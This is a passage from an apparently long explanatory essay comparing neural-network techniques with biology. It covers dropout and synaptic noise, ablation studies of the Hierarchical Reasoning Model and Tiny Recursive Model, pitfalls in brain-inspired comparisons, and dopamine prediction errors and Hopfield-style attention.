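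Because of this arithmetic, Srivastava and colleagues saw dropout as an efficient way to average a vast number of networks. They compared it with Bayesian neural networks, which average more correctly because they give more weight to models that fit the data better. On a small genetics data set, where a higher score is better, an ordinary network scored 440, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian network 623. Dropout closed about 70 per cent of the gap, as one would expect from a rough average. However, Srivastava and colleagues also found that individual units learned clearer features with dropout, such as edges and strokes, and they thought this was probably the main reason for the lower error. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

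The best-known dropout results are on handwritten digits. A standard network had an error rate of 1.60 per cent, dropout lowered it to 1.35, and also changing the activation function lowered it to 1.25. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of dropout, because the standard network dated from 2003 and was smaller. In a fairer test on a single network design, a penalty on large weights gave an error rate of 1.62 per cent, and adding dropout lowered it to 1.25, or about 37 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits.

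The benefit of dropout also depended on the amount of training data. With only 100 or 500 digits, dropout did not help, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. The benefit grew with more data, then shrank once there was enough to make overfitting unlikely.

### Whether language models still use it

Large language models have mostly been at the data-rich end of that range. The usual rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 3 billion tokens for a model with 150 million parameters, and the model typically trains on each text once. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, reports that most models since GPT-2 (2019) have not used dropout, and suspects that GPT-2 used it only because the original transformer did.

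Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether language models should be trained without dropout. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters in a single pass over the data, with dropout rates (the share of units removed) of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The models without dropout were better at predicting text and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Models trained with dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training, as earlier work had recommended, also did worse than those without it.

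Developers may soon have to train on the same text more than once, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*). Dropout can help again when data is repeated. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. A dropout rate of 0.1 in the layers between the attention layers raised its average score on six benchmarks from 46.83 to 51.30. A rate of 0.5, the standard choice in 2014, was too high. Dropout on the attention weights stopped the held-out loss from rising but did little to improve the benchmark scores.

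Gao and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay, which raised the average to 49.95, but they tested settings only up to 0.5. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the best settings for repeated data were 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. It is therefore unclear whether dropout would still outperform well-tuned weight decay.

Experiments with random masking, a technique related to dropout, suggest that a little of the advantage would remain. Diffusion language models learn by filling in randomly masked tokens. Xu and colleagues found that, with the usual weight decay, such a model reached a lower loss than an ordinary one on repeated data (3.60 against 3.88). Strong weight decay removed the diffusion model's advantage (3.48 against 3.42). When they added random masking to an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model that already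 had strong weight decay, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that masking helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

Other sources of randomness also help when a model trains on repeated data. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 per cent of input tokens with random ones, which lowered the best loss from 4.015 to 3.841 and delayed overfitting from the 16th pass to the 28th. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, cut the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.124 to 2.977 by computing each correction from 64 sequences instead of 512. Smaller batches give noisier corrections, and Min thinks this noise is probably what limits overfitting. Hinton's argument about the brain also starts from the premise that noise is useful when data are scarce.

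### Synapses that fail

The slice recordings by Dürst and colleagues, with an average release probability of 0.26, are fairly typical. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, give a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for synapses in the central nervous system, with experiments in living animals towards the low end. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* uses a less direct method, combining physiological data with a model of energy use, and arrives at 0.45 for the visual cortex of adult rats and 0.31 for that of cats. Branco, Marra and Staras (2010) note in *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses* that release probability is hard to measure directly at single synapses.

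The simplest model of release assumes that each site releases or fails independently of the others. If one spike reaches ten release sites and each has a release probability of 0.3, the mean number of releases is 10 × 0.3 = 3 and the variance is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1. All ten sites fail together less than 3 per cent of the time.

Dropout removes a whole unit, so with p = 0.3 either all of the same ten connections carry the signal or none do. The mean is still 3, but the variance is 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21, ten times as high. A neuron whose synapses fail independently still reaches some of its targets on almost every spike. Synaptic failure therefore does much less to force the rest of the network to manage without any particular neuron, which is what dropout was designed to do.

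Release also depends on the synapse's recent activity. Calcium left over from one spike can make release more likely at the next (facilitation), while a synapse that has used up its ready packets of transmitter becomes less likely to release (depression). Suppose a site has one packet ready, releases it with a probability of 0.5, and cannot replace it before the next spike. The chance of release at the second spike is zero if the first spike released the packet, and 0.25 overall. In dropout, by contrast, each draw is independent of the last. Rusakov and colleagues suggest that these changes in release probability are not strictly noise, because they may carry information about recent activity.

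Over longer periods, learning may adjust release probability too. Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, modelled this in an artificial network that classifies handwritten digits. Each connection transmits at random with its own probability, which rises when training requires a large change in the connection's strength and falls otherwise, down to a minimum of 0.25. After training, a few connections transmitted reliably and most did not. Removing the unreliable connections first did less damage than removing connections at random.

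Schug and colleagues compared this network with one that had no randomness and one in which every connection had the same fixed probability. They used average connection strength as a stand-in for energy use. The network with learned probabilities needed the least energy for the information it extracted, and the network with a fixed probability needed the most. Dropout also uses a fixed probability, though for units instead of connections. It therefore lacks the adjustable probability, which matters more than the randomness if the model is a good guide.

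The brain's noise also never stops, whereas engineers switch dropout off after training because a thinned network makes worse predictions than the full one. An animal keeps learning while it acts, and its synapses fail throughout. It must therefore tolerate the noise or average it out over many cells. Averaging works for independent synaptic failures but not for noise that neurons share.

In *Neuroplasticity in Artificial Intelligence*, Li, Milling and Schuller (2025) compare dropout to a third biological process, the programmed death of neurons. This is the loosest of the three comparisons, because a dropped unit has an even chance of returning for the next example, while a dead neuron never returns. They also discuss permanently pruning units from a network, which is much closer to neuron death.

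### Neurons that fire irregularly

Physiologists often compare irregular firing with a Poisson process, in which the chance of a spike in the next instant does not depend on when earlier spikes occurred. The variance of the spike count then equals its mean, so their ratio, the Fano factor, is 1. The V4 recordings of monkeys paying attention had an average Fano factor of about 0.88. For a neuron that fires 20 spikes on average, this gives a standard deviation of 4.2 spikes, compared with 4.5 for a Poisson process.

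A neuron can have a Fano factor near 1 even if its individual spikes are not random. If it fired exactly 16 evenly spaced spikes on half the trials and 24 on the other half, it would have a mean of 20, a variance of 16 and a Fano factor of 0.8. Denfield and colleagues argued that fluctuating attention could produce slow changes in firing rate like these. A real neuron also cannot be perfectly Poisson, because it needs a moment to recover after each spike.

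In one respect, irregular firing resembles dropout more than synaptic failure does, because when a neuron stays silent, all its targets lose its signal at once. A Poisson neuron averaging 20 spikes a second would fire in only about 18 per cent of 10-millisecond windows, so over such short periods it seems to drop in and out. But one averaging 100 spikes a second would fire in 63 per cent. The chance of silence depends on how active the neuron is, whereas dropout removes strongly and weakly active units equally often.

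### Hinton's argument about random spikes

In a 2012 lecture, Hinton argued that random spikes work better than precise numbers for the kind of processing the brain has to do, and that machine learning had recently shown this, according to the abstract in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning*. He was explaining why cortical neurons seem to send spikes at random times, which looks like a clumsy way to process signals, when a neuron could communicate a number very accurately through the exact time of a spike.

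Hinton explains the reasoning more clearly in his slides for another talk, *How to do backpropagation in a brain*. He notes that people have about 10¹⁴ synapses and live for about 10⁹ seconds, which leaves 100,000 synapses to train for every second of life. (A billion seconds is only 32 years, but doubling it changes little.) By engineering standards, the brain has far too many parameters for its data. Hinton argues that adding strong noise to the activity of a big network is a good way to use so many parameters, because it has the same benefits as averaging many models and needs much less hardware. In this "small data regime", sending random spikes is better than sending exact values.

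Hinton's slides distinguish the Poisson noise of random spikes from multiplicative noise, the kind dropout adds. They differ when activity is concentrated in a few neurons. Poisson noise gives a total variance of 10 whether ten units each have an activity of 1 or one unit has an activity of 10. Dropout with p = 0.5, scaled to preserve the mean, gives 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. Hinton therefore says that multiplicative noise penalises sparse codes, in which few neurons are active, while Poisson noise is neutral. The penalty may not matter much in practice, since Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout made activity in their networks sparser.

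Experience with language models supports the first step of the argument, because dropout and other kinds of noise helped when data were scarce, and dropout did harm when data were plentiful. The digit experiments fit the argument less well. Their network had about 4 million weights, and with 500 training digits, or about 8,000 weights per example, the data were too scarce for dropout to help. By Hinton's count, the brain has 100,000 synapses per second of experience, which puts it even further into the range where dropout did not help.

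A defender of the argument could reply that a second of experience teaches far more than one labelled digit, or that stronger noise would have helped with 500 digits. But the first reply also weakens the argument, because the more a person learns from each second, the less the brain is short of data and the less it needs a regularizer. The argument works only if the brain has enough data for noise to help but not so much that it doesn't need a regularizer, and counting synapses and seconds cannot show that it does.

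Even if noise improves learning in the brain, that would not show that neurons evolved to be noisy for this reason. The noise could have another cause, with the benefit to learning as a by-product.

### Other explanations of the noise

Saving energy is the best-developed alternative explanation for synaptic failure. Rusakov and colleagues explain that a neuron receives about 1,000 inputs but rarely keeps up more than 100 spikes a second, so it cannot pass on most of the information that reaches it. A synapse that skips some spikes therefore saves transmitter and loses little information. Calculations of the information conveyed per release put the best release probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which matches the measured range. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the range covers more than half of all possible values. Schug and colleagues found that random release saved energy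 in their network only when learning set the release probabilities.

The physical limits of small synapses must explain part of the noise. Packets of transmitter vary in their contents, and receptors bind it at random. But the nervous system can build reliable connections where it needs them. The junction between nerve and muscle rarely fails because it has so many release sites, even though each one is unreliable. The cortex could presumably do the same, but this would take more space and transmitter, so the explanations from physical limits and from energy overlap.

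Failures may even help the receiving side of the synapse by giving its receptors time to recover. In the model described in *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength*, receptors become temporarily unresponsive after a release. At 20 spikes a second, a synapse with a release probability of 0.2 produced about three times as much current per release as one that released every time. The less reliable synapse would therefore deliver roughly 60 per cent of the current with a fifth of the transmitter.

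Noise can also help a neuron detect a weak signal. If a neuron's input stays just below its firing threshold, the neuron never fires, but added noise will sometimes push the input over the threshold. Rusakov and colleagues simulated a neuron with 50 synapses and found that it fired more often when the synapses' responses varied. But making the neuron more excitable worked even better, so a neuron with a well-set threshold would not need the noise. They suggest that noise may still be useful because learning keeps changing the strengths of synapses, so the best threshold keeps changing too.

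According to the sampling explanation, the brain represents uncertainty through variable activity. If a shape in the dark is probably a cat but might be a bag, activity could switch between the two interpretations and spend more time on the likelier one. Engineers can similarly get a rough measure of a network's uncertainty by leaving dropout on after training, running the same input many times and measuring the spread of the answers. If the sampling explanation is right, activity should vary more when the evidence is ambiguous, which does not follow from the regularization argument.

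Noise might instead help the brain explore. A synapse that happens to release transmitter just before a reward could become stronger, so the brain would learn by trying random variations and keeping those that worked. In his slides, Hinton dismisses learning rules of this type as inefficient and asks whether evolution could have found nothing better. When 10¹⁴ synapses vary at once, a single reward does carry very little information about any one of them. Exploration is more plausible for a small circuit, or for noise that affects whole actions.

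Synaptic failure and irregular firing may have different causes. According to Rusakov and colleagues, recent theories hold that a cortical neuron's average input usually stays below threshold, so the neuron fires only when fluctuations push its input above threshold. If so, irregular spikes result from how the circuit operates, whether or not they improve learning.

If experimenters could quiet the noise in a trained animal's brain, they could tell some of these explanations apart. If the noise is a regularizer, the animal should immediately perform at least as well as before, as a network does when engineers switch dropout off, but what it learns afterward should transfer less well to new situations. If the noise represents uncertainty, the animal should immediately become worse at judging how far to trust what it sees. If synaptic failures mainly save energy, the clearest effect of preventing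 them should be that the brain uses more energy.

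## Experiments that put missing biological detail back

Noise is difficult to reduce in a living brain, but researchers can add it to an artificial network with a few lines of code. The same is true of many other biological details that the standard techniques leave out. To test whether a detail matters, researchers can train one network with it and one without it, then compare the results. They can also start with a network that already has the detail and remove it, which is called an ablation.

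The comparison is fair only if the two networks are otherwise equal, and they usually can't be equal in every respect. Suppose a network has two modules of four layers each, and runs the first module four times and the second twice to produce an output. It stores the weights of 8 layers but does as much computation as 24. An ordinary 8-layer network matches its number of weights but does a third of the computation. An ordinary 24-layer network matches its computation but has three times as many weights. With either as the control, the mismatch may account for part of any difference in scores.

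### Top-down control in an image network

Self-attention has no separate source of control like the frontal cortex in vision. Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, added one to an image network. One pathway extracts features from the image layer by layer. A second pathway runs back down through the layers and produces an attention map for each. On the next pass over the image, the network multiplies each layer's features by its map, so a feature with a value of 4 becomes 6 where the map is 1.5 and 2 where it is 0.5. The maps are uniform on the first pass. On later passes, they can reflect what the network has already detected, its current task, or a prompt such as the digit to look for.

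Salehi and colleagues trained one network on seven tasks, using pictures made of handwritten digits. In one task, eight digits surrounded an arrow, and the network had to name the digit that the arrow pointed to. It got 99 per cent right. Its training included the correct digit but not where to look, yet the network's maps highlighted the arrow first and then the digit. The network did less well when it had to find a digit named in a prompt. Its attention accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

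These scores show that the mechanism works, but only a comparison with a network that lacks it can show what it contributes. Salehi and colleagues also made such comparisons and report that attention made learning faster and object recognition more accurate. It also made recognition more robust in composite pictures made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. It is harder to tell which part of the design produced these gains, because the network has more than the multiplying maps. It also has recurrent layers that serve as working memory, sideways connections between the pathways and several passes over each image, and it learns partly from maps that mark where the objects are. Salehi and colleagues wanted to study attention, not to improve artificial networks, so they had less need than an engineer would to separate these parts.

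### Dale's principle and alternatives to backpropagation

Other experiments restrict a network instead of adding to it, such as by requiring it to follow Dale's principle, with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. Etter reports that such networks train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that the inhibition centres and standardises the excitatory signals, which means subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Signals of 6, 8 and 10, for example, become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Many ordinary networks, including transformers, already have normalization layers that do much the same calculation, so the restored detail did not give engineers anything new.

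Researchers have also tried to replace backpropagation with methods that neurons could plausibly carry out. Etter describes sign symmetry, which sends errors back through connections that copy only the sign of each forward weight, so weights of 0.8 and 0.1 are both copied simply as positive. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its accuracy came close to that of backpropagation in some cases. Another method, target propagation, gives each layer the activity it should have had instead of an error. Early versions worked poorly because the network had to learn to run each layer in reverse and did so imperfectly. A later correction brought the results closer to those of backpropagation.

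Results like these strengthen the case that a brain could train many layers of neurons. They give engineers little reason to switch from backpropagation, because researchers are still trying to make the alternatives perform as well.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Several independent groups have examined the components of one brain-inspired design, which makes it a good test of how much the biology contributed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, introduced a small network for solving puzzles in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM). They cited three principles of brain organisation: the cortex processes information in a hierarchy of areas, the higher areas work more slowly, and feedback loops refine activity over time.

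HRM has a fast module and a slow module, each a four-layer transformer. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's result. HRM runs this cycle twice, applying 24 layers in total with the weights of 8, and then reads its answer from the slow module. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the modules are abstractions that "do not map directly to specific neural oscillation frequencies".

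They also gave biological reasons for how HRM trains and when it stops:

- HRM repeats the whole calculation up to 16 times per puzzle, starting each time from the states it has reached, and training corrects the weights after every repeat. Wang and colleagues compared this outer loop to brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs.
- A learned signal decides when to stop repeating. They compared this to the way people alternate between automatic and deliberate thinking.
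- Backpropagation runs only through the last update of each module, not through the whole sequence. This saves memory, and they argued that it is closer to what neurons could do.

HRM had 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 examples per task. It scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent. HRM also solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and found the shortest path through 74.5 per cent of large mazes. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on the other two tests.

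Wang and colleagues' comparison with the transformer is weaker evidence for the hierarchy than it looks, because HRM added both the fast and slow modules and the adaptive outer loop. Either could have produced the gain.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with recordings from mouse cortex. After training, activity in HRM's slow module varied along about three times as many independent dimensions as activity in its fast module. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. The corresponding ratio in mice was about 2.25. Wang and colleagues called this evidence correlational, so it can't show that HRM solved puzzles because of the resemblance.

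### What happened when other researchers removed the parts

Two months later, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published its own analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). It confirmed that HRM was impressive for its size, scoring 32 per cent on hidden tasks. The team then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, and kept the rest of the procedure, including the outer loop. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also did more computation, so the hierarchy may account for less than those 5 points.

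The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one repeat raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight loops instead of one doubled it. Most of the benefit came from looping during training. A network trained with up to 16 loops but tested with only one still scored over 15 points more than a network trained with one.

ARC Prize also found that HRM was learning particular tasks more than a general ability to infer rules. Each ARC task includes a few worked examples, and HRM trained on the examples from the tasks it would be tested on, though never on the test answers. When the team removed all the other training tasks, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. At test time, HRM receives a code that identifies the puzzle instead of the worked examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that code. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle with a new code, whereas a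 person can work out a rule from examples seen for the first time.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), at MIT, published a critique that is also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers, which kept the network the same size. This single-module network did about as well on Sudoku as the version with both modules. They also questioned whether the shortened backpropagation was distinctively brain-like. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn each step separately too, and they were designed that way without a theory of the brain.

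*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) repeated the comparison, setting HRM against a transformer that updates a single state 16 times, with no division into fast and slow parts. This simpler network solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM, so the hierarchy was not clearly useful on this task. The repetition clearly was, since an ordinary transformer that made only one pass did much worse, with more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong.

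Rodrigues and Kang also interfered with the two modules while HRM was running. On Sudoku, the slow module held the developing solution, as expected of a slow planner, and preventing the fast module from carrying its state forward made almost no difference. On mazes, however, replacing the fast module's state with one from a different maze ruined about half of the paths that HRM would otherwise have found, while doing the same to the slow module had little effect until the final step. The two modules therefore do not have the fixed roles of planner and worker that the comparison with the cortex implies.

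### A smaller network without the biological argument

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that HRM's biological justification made it "incredibly hard to parse out" why the network was designed as it was. Wang and colleagues had not published an ablation table, so readers couldn't tell which parts helped. Jolicoeur-Martineau offered a plainer interpretation, in which the slow state is the current answer and the fast state is a scratchpad for improving it. On this view, the network needs the scratchpad to keep track of how it reached its answer, and a separate state for the answer so that it doesn't have to store the answer in the scratchpad.

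The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) applies this interpretation. A single two-layer network updates the scratchpad six times and then updates the answer once. It does not need separate modules for the two jobs, because it receives the puzzle only when updating the scratchpad. TRM keeps HRM's outer loop, but backpropagation runs through a complete round of seven updates instead of just the last two. With 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM, it scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 85.3 per cent on the mazes. ARC Prize gave it first place in its 2025 paper awards.

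Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part at a time and measured the effect on Sudoku:

| Network | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 |
| TRM | 87.4 |
| TRM with two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4 |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9 |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6 |
| TRM with HRM's shortened backpropagation | 56.5 |

The shortened backpropagation reduced accuracy by far the most. Wang and colleagues had justified it both on biological grounds and with a theorem that correcting only the last update is a good approximation once the states have stopped changing. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM applies the shortcut after only four updates, when the states are probably still changing. The shortcut saved memory, but it is the clearest case in HRM of a feature that its designers defended as more biologically plausible and that, at least in TRM, greatly reduced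 accuracy.

The rest of the table is consistent with part of the original idea, since two states worked better than one or seven. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the separate modules and the explanation in terms of the cortex but kept the two speeds. TRM still updates its scratchpad six times as often as its answer. The table doesn't show how TRM would do if it updated both equally often.

### How the original authors responded

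ARC Prize discussed its analysis with the HRM team and reports the team's explanation for using puzzle codes. The team had tried giving HRM the worked examples instead. They said this worked well with larger collections of similar puzzles, but the codes worked much better with the small amount of data that ARC provides. This explanation has no bearing on whether the hierarchy helped.

Sapient continued to credit the architecture publicly after ARC Prize found that the outer loop contributed more. Three months after that finding, the Fortune article *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* (Roytburg, 2025) quoted Sapient's co-founder William Chen as saying that HRM gained its depth of reasoning "just with a change in the architecture".

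A more substantial response came in May 2026, although it does not address ARC Prize's ablations. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), four of whom had worked on the original HRM, adapted the design to language. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters and compared it with a transformer of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation. HRM scored 60.7 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 53.2 for the transformer, and 84.5 against 75.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

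These are good results for the architecture, and the control is much better than the one in the 2025 paper, but the training method mattered more. Wang and colleagues trained the models to predict only the answers, not the questions, and let them read each whole question at once. These two changes raised the ordinary transformer's MMLU score by 12.6 points, from 40.6 to 53.2. Switching from the transformer to HRM added another 7.6 points.

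*HRM-Text* also reverses one of the results from Sudoku. At 600 million parameters, HRM did about as well as TRM on most tests with half the computation. At 1 billion parameters, TRM's training became unstable. Separate fast and slow modules may be useful in a large language model even though they hurt performance on Sudoku. However, the comparison may favour HRM, because HRM's developers ran it and had devised new methods to keep HRM's training stable. They also gave the larger TRM fewer repeats to keep its computation equal, and thought this probably caused the instability.

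One change brought the new design closer to the critics' position. Backpropagation starts with the last two updates, as in the original HRM, but extends to the last five as training goes on. Wang and colleagues again cited biology in support, including evidence that reward signals in the brain shift from the reward itself to earlier cues, although in 2025 the brain had been a reason to keep backpropagation short. A biological argument that can support either choice is little help to an engineer deciding between them.

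### Which details helped

Repeated processing has the best record in these experiments. HRM, TRM and the single-state transformer all solved hard puzzles by going over them many times, and the image network of Salehi and colleagues processes each image more than once. *HRM-Text* reports that language models with loops generally did better than ordinary transformers of the same size, though less consistently against larger ones that used as much computation as the looped models. The cortex is full of feedback loops, so this is a real similarity, but an engineer who only wanted more computation from the same weights would also use a loop.

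Learning when to stop reduced computation and sometimes improved accuracy. HRM learned a stopping signal during training, but its published code did not use the signal at test time and almost always ran all 16 repeats. When Ge and colleagues used the signal to stop the network, its Sudoku accuracy rose from about 55 per cent to over 90, and it needed fewer steps. They suggest that the extra repeats had been spoiling grids that were already correct. ARC Prize had found that the number of repeats at test time made little difference, but it used different puzzles. Wang and colleagues also reported that extra computation at test time helped little on ARC tasks, which usually need only a few transformations.

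The restrictions did worse. Dale's principle made no difference to training efficiency. Shortened backpropagation reduced accuracy, and so did subtractive gates in the larger language models that Costa and colleagues trained. This is generally to be expected, because a restriction can only take options away. A network that is free to mix positive and negative weights can still learn to keep them apart if doing so reduces its errors.

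A restriction can still help when data are scarce, because it limits overfitting. This might explain why TRM's single shared network helped with 1,000 Sudoku puzzles but hurt with billions of words. Jolicoeur-Martineau also suspected that small networks did well on the puzzles because they overfitted less, but had no theory to support this. If this explanation is right, whether a biological restriction helps may depend more on the amount of data than on how closely the restriction copies the brain.

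### Why the comparisons can mislead

A new design can look good because it is compared with weak alternatives. *Rethinking Intelligence* (Liu, 2026) presents LuminaNet, an image network that grows its own wiring. It starts as a dozen or so unconnected clusters of units, and whenever learning stalls, it splits a cluster, enlarges one, or adds or prunes a connection. The best version correctly classified 74.0 per cent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test, about 5 points more than AlexNet, a well-known design from 2012. But Liu trained the other networks without their usual schedules for reducing the learning rate, to compare the architectures without "training tricks", and most of them became much less accurate as a result. One of them, DenseNet, still scored 90.1 per cent with fewer than half as many parameters as LuminaNet.

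Liu also reports that cutting all the connections between clusters reduced LuminaNet's accuracy from 74.0 to 23.3 per cent, and considers this consistent with the organisation of the human brain. But almost any network would fail if its parts could not exchange information, so the result does not show that connections a network grows itself are better than those an engineer designs. LuminaNet's efficiency is more interesting. On a collection of simple stories, its perplexity was slightly worse than that of a one-layer transformer (8.4 against 8.1), but it needed about a quarter less computation and nearly half as much memory. It is unknown whether a network with many layers would show the same reductions.

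Unequal tuning causes a similar problem, and it can favour critics as well as inventors. Jolicoeur-Martineau stabilised TRM by keeping a running average of its weights, a common technique that HRM had not used. Without it, TRM's Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 79.9 per cent, so its lead over HRM is not due only to dropping the biological design. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that generating 1,000 answers and taking a vote added almost 11 points to TRM's ARC-AGI-1 score. HRM used the same kind of voting, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but neither score measures how well the network does with a single attempt.

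Results on small tasks don't always carry over to other tasks. In the version of TRM that solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau had replaced machine attention with fixed connections between the squares, which suit a grid that always has 81 of them. With attention, TRM solved 74.7 per cent. On the mazes, it solved 85.3 per cent with attention and none without it.

Hardware also influences which features look useful. Graphics processors are most efficient when they do the same calculation on many examples at once. Partly for this reason, HRM's published code ran every puzzle for the same number of steps, which hid the benefit of learned stopping until Ge and colleagues changed the code. Jolicoeur-Martineau could not test TRM with some of the longer sequences of updates because backpropagation through them needed more memory than the machine had. Features that need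 many steps in a row, or a different number of steps for each example, therefore start at a disadvantage that they would not have in a brain.

Failed attempts are the hardest problem to correct for, because researchers often don't publish them. Suppose 20 groups each add a different useless feature to a network, and chance differences between training runs produce an apparent gain for one group in ten. If only those two groups publish, readers will see two brain-inspired improvements and no failures. Jolicoeur-Martineau did list ideas that had not worked. One was to let the states settle properly before correcting the weights, which would have provided the missing justification for HRM's shortened backpropagation, but this slowed training and made the results worse.

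Etter acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to build neuroscience into artificial networks, and suggests that the failures often reflect how little we understand about the brain's calculations. This is probably true of some of them. But no experiment could count against the idea that copying the brain helps if researchers treat every success as support for it and blame every failure on inaccurate copying. In a fairer test, researchers would say in advance which detail should help, on which task and by roughly how much.

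## Circuit models and brain recordings: do brains use these techniques anyway?

An engineer can invent a technique without thinking about the brain and still arrive at something the brain uses. Hassabis and colleagues think such convergence should influence where AI researchers direct their effort. They expect further work on an underperforming algorithm to be worthwhile if neuroscientists find that it is central to how the brain works.

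On a more cautious view, convergence with the brain is a useful clue that an algorithm is good for machine learning, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Weight sharing made convolutional networks practical even though recordings from the visual cortex contradict it, and an algorithm that suits slow, noisy cells with little energy to spare may still be a poor choice for a graphics processor. The clue helps most when several algorithms do about equally well on the usual engineering tests, because resemblance to the brain can then help researchers choose between them.

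A match between an algorithm and brain activity is a weaker clue when neuroscientists were looking for that algorithm. They have taken many of their theories from engineering and physics, and one observation can often fit several of them. Random spikes, for instance, resemble dropout but also fit theories of sampling and exploration. A match is more convincing when researchers recorded the activity for other reasons and the algorithm then explained its details.

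### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best example is temporal-difference learning, which grew partly out of research on animal conditioning but not out of findings about dopamine. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys as they learned that a signal, such as a light, predicted a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired when the light appeared and hardly responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped below its usual rate around the time the juice was due.

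In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this activity matched the error in temporal-difference learning, which is positive when prospects turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. If the juice is worth 1, the errors are:

| | Before training | After training | After training, juice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the light appears | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| When the juice is due | 1 | 0 | −1 |

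The −1 is the most persuasive part of the match because nothing happens at that moment, so a neuron that responded only to lights and juice would not change its firing. Schultz was also not looking for prediction errors when he made the first recordings.

In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested whether animals learn from this signal, which recordings alone could not show. They used rats that had learned to expect sugar after a sound. Such rats normally learn little about a second cue that accompanies the sound, because the sugar no longer surprises them. When the experimenters activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, creating an artificial prediction error, the rats learned more about the second cue.

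Later studies complicated this account by showing that some dopamine neurons respond to movement or unpleasant events. Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how large a reward must be to raise their firing. A single shared error would not produce these differences, but a newer engineering method does, because its units learn a range of optimistic and pessimistic predictions.

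Dopamine can also rise steadily as a rat approaches a familiar goal, even though a simple, fully trained temporal-difference model would produce no prediction error there. Kim and colleagues moved mice abruptly through a virtual corridor and found that dopamine followed changes in predicted reward, as a more elaborate version of the model predicts. Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that a different rule fits better, in which animals look back from a reward to find what preceded it. Other researchers have defended temporal-difference explanations of such results.

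There is therefore good evidence that many dopamine neurons signal something close to a reward prediction error, and that the signal drives learning. There is less evidence that the brain computes this signal with the temporal-difference algorithm, partly because researchers have adjusted the algorithm to fit new findings.

### Attention as a form of memory

Evidence that brains compute transformer attention is at a much earlier stage. It consists mainly of mathematical resemblances and proposed circuits, many of which start from the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of memory that stores patterns and recovers a complete one from a partial or noisy cue. The original version holds only about 14 patterns with 100 neurons, even if small errors are acceptable.

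*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the Hopfield network whose storage capacity grows exponentially with the length of the patterns. The network takes the dot product of the cue with every stored pattern, multiplies the results by a constant β, applies softmax, and replaces the cue with the average of the patterns, weighted by the softmax outputs.

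Suppose the network stores (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the cue is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the first pattern with half its entries missing. The cue's dot products with the two patterns are 2 and 0. If β is 2, the softmax weights on the patterns are about 0.98 and 0.02, and a single update gives roughly (1, 0.96, −0.96, −1), which is very close to the first pattern.

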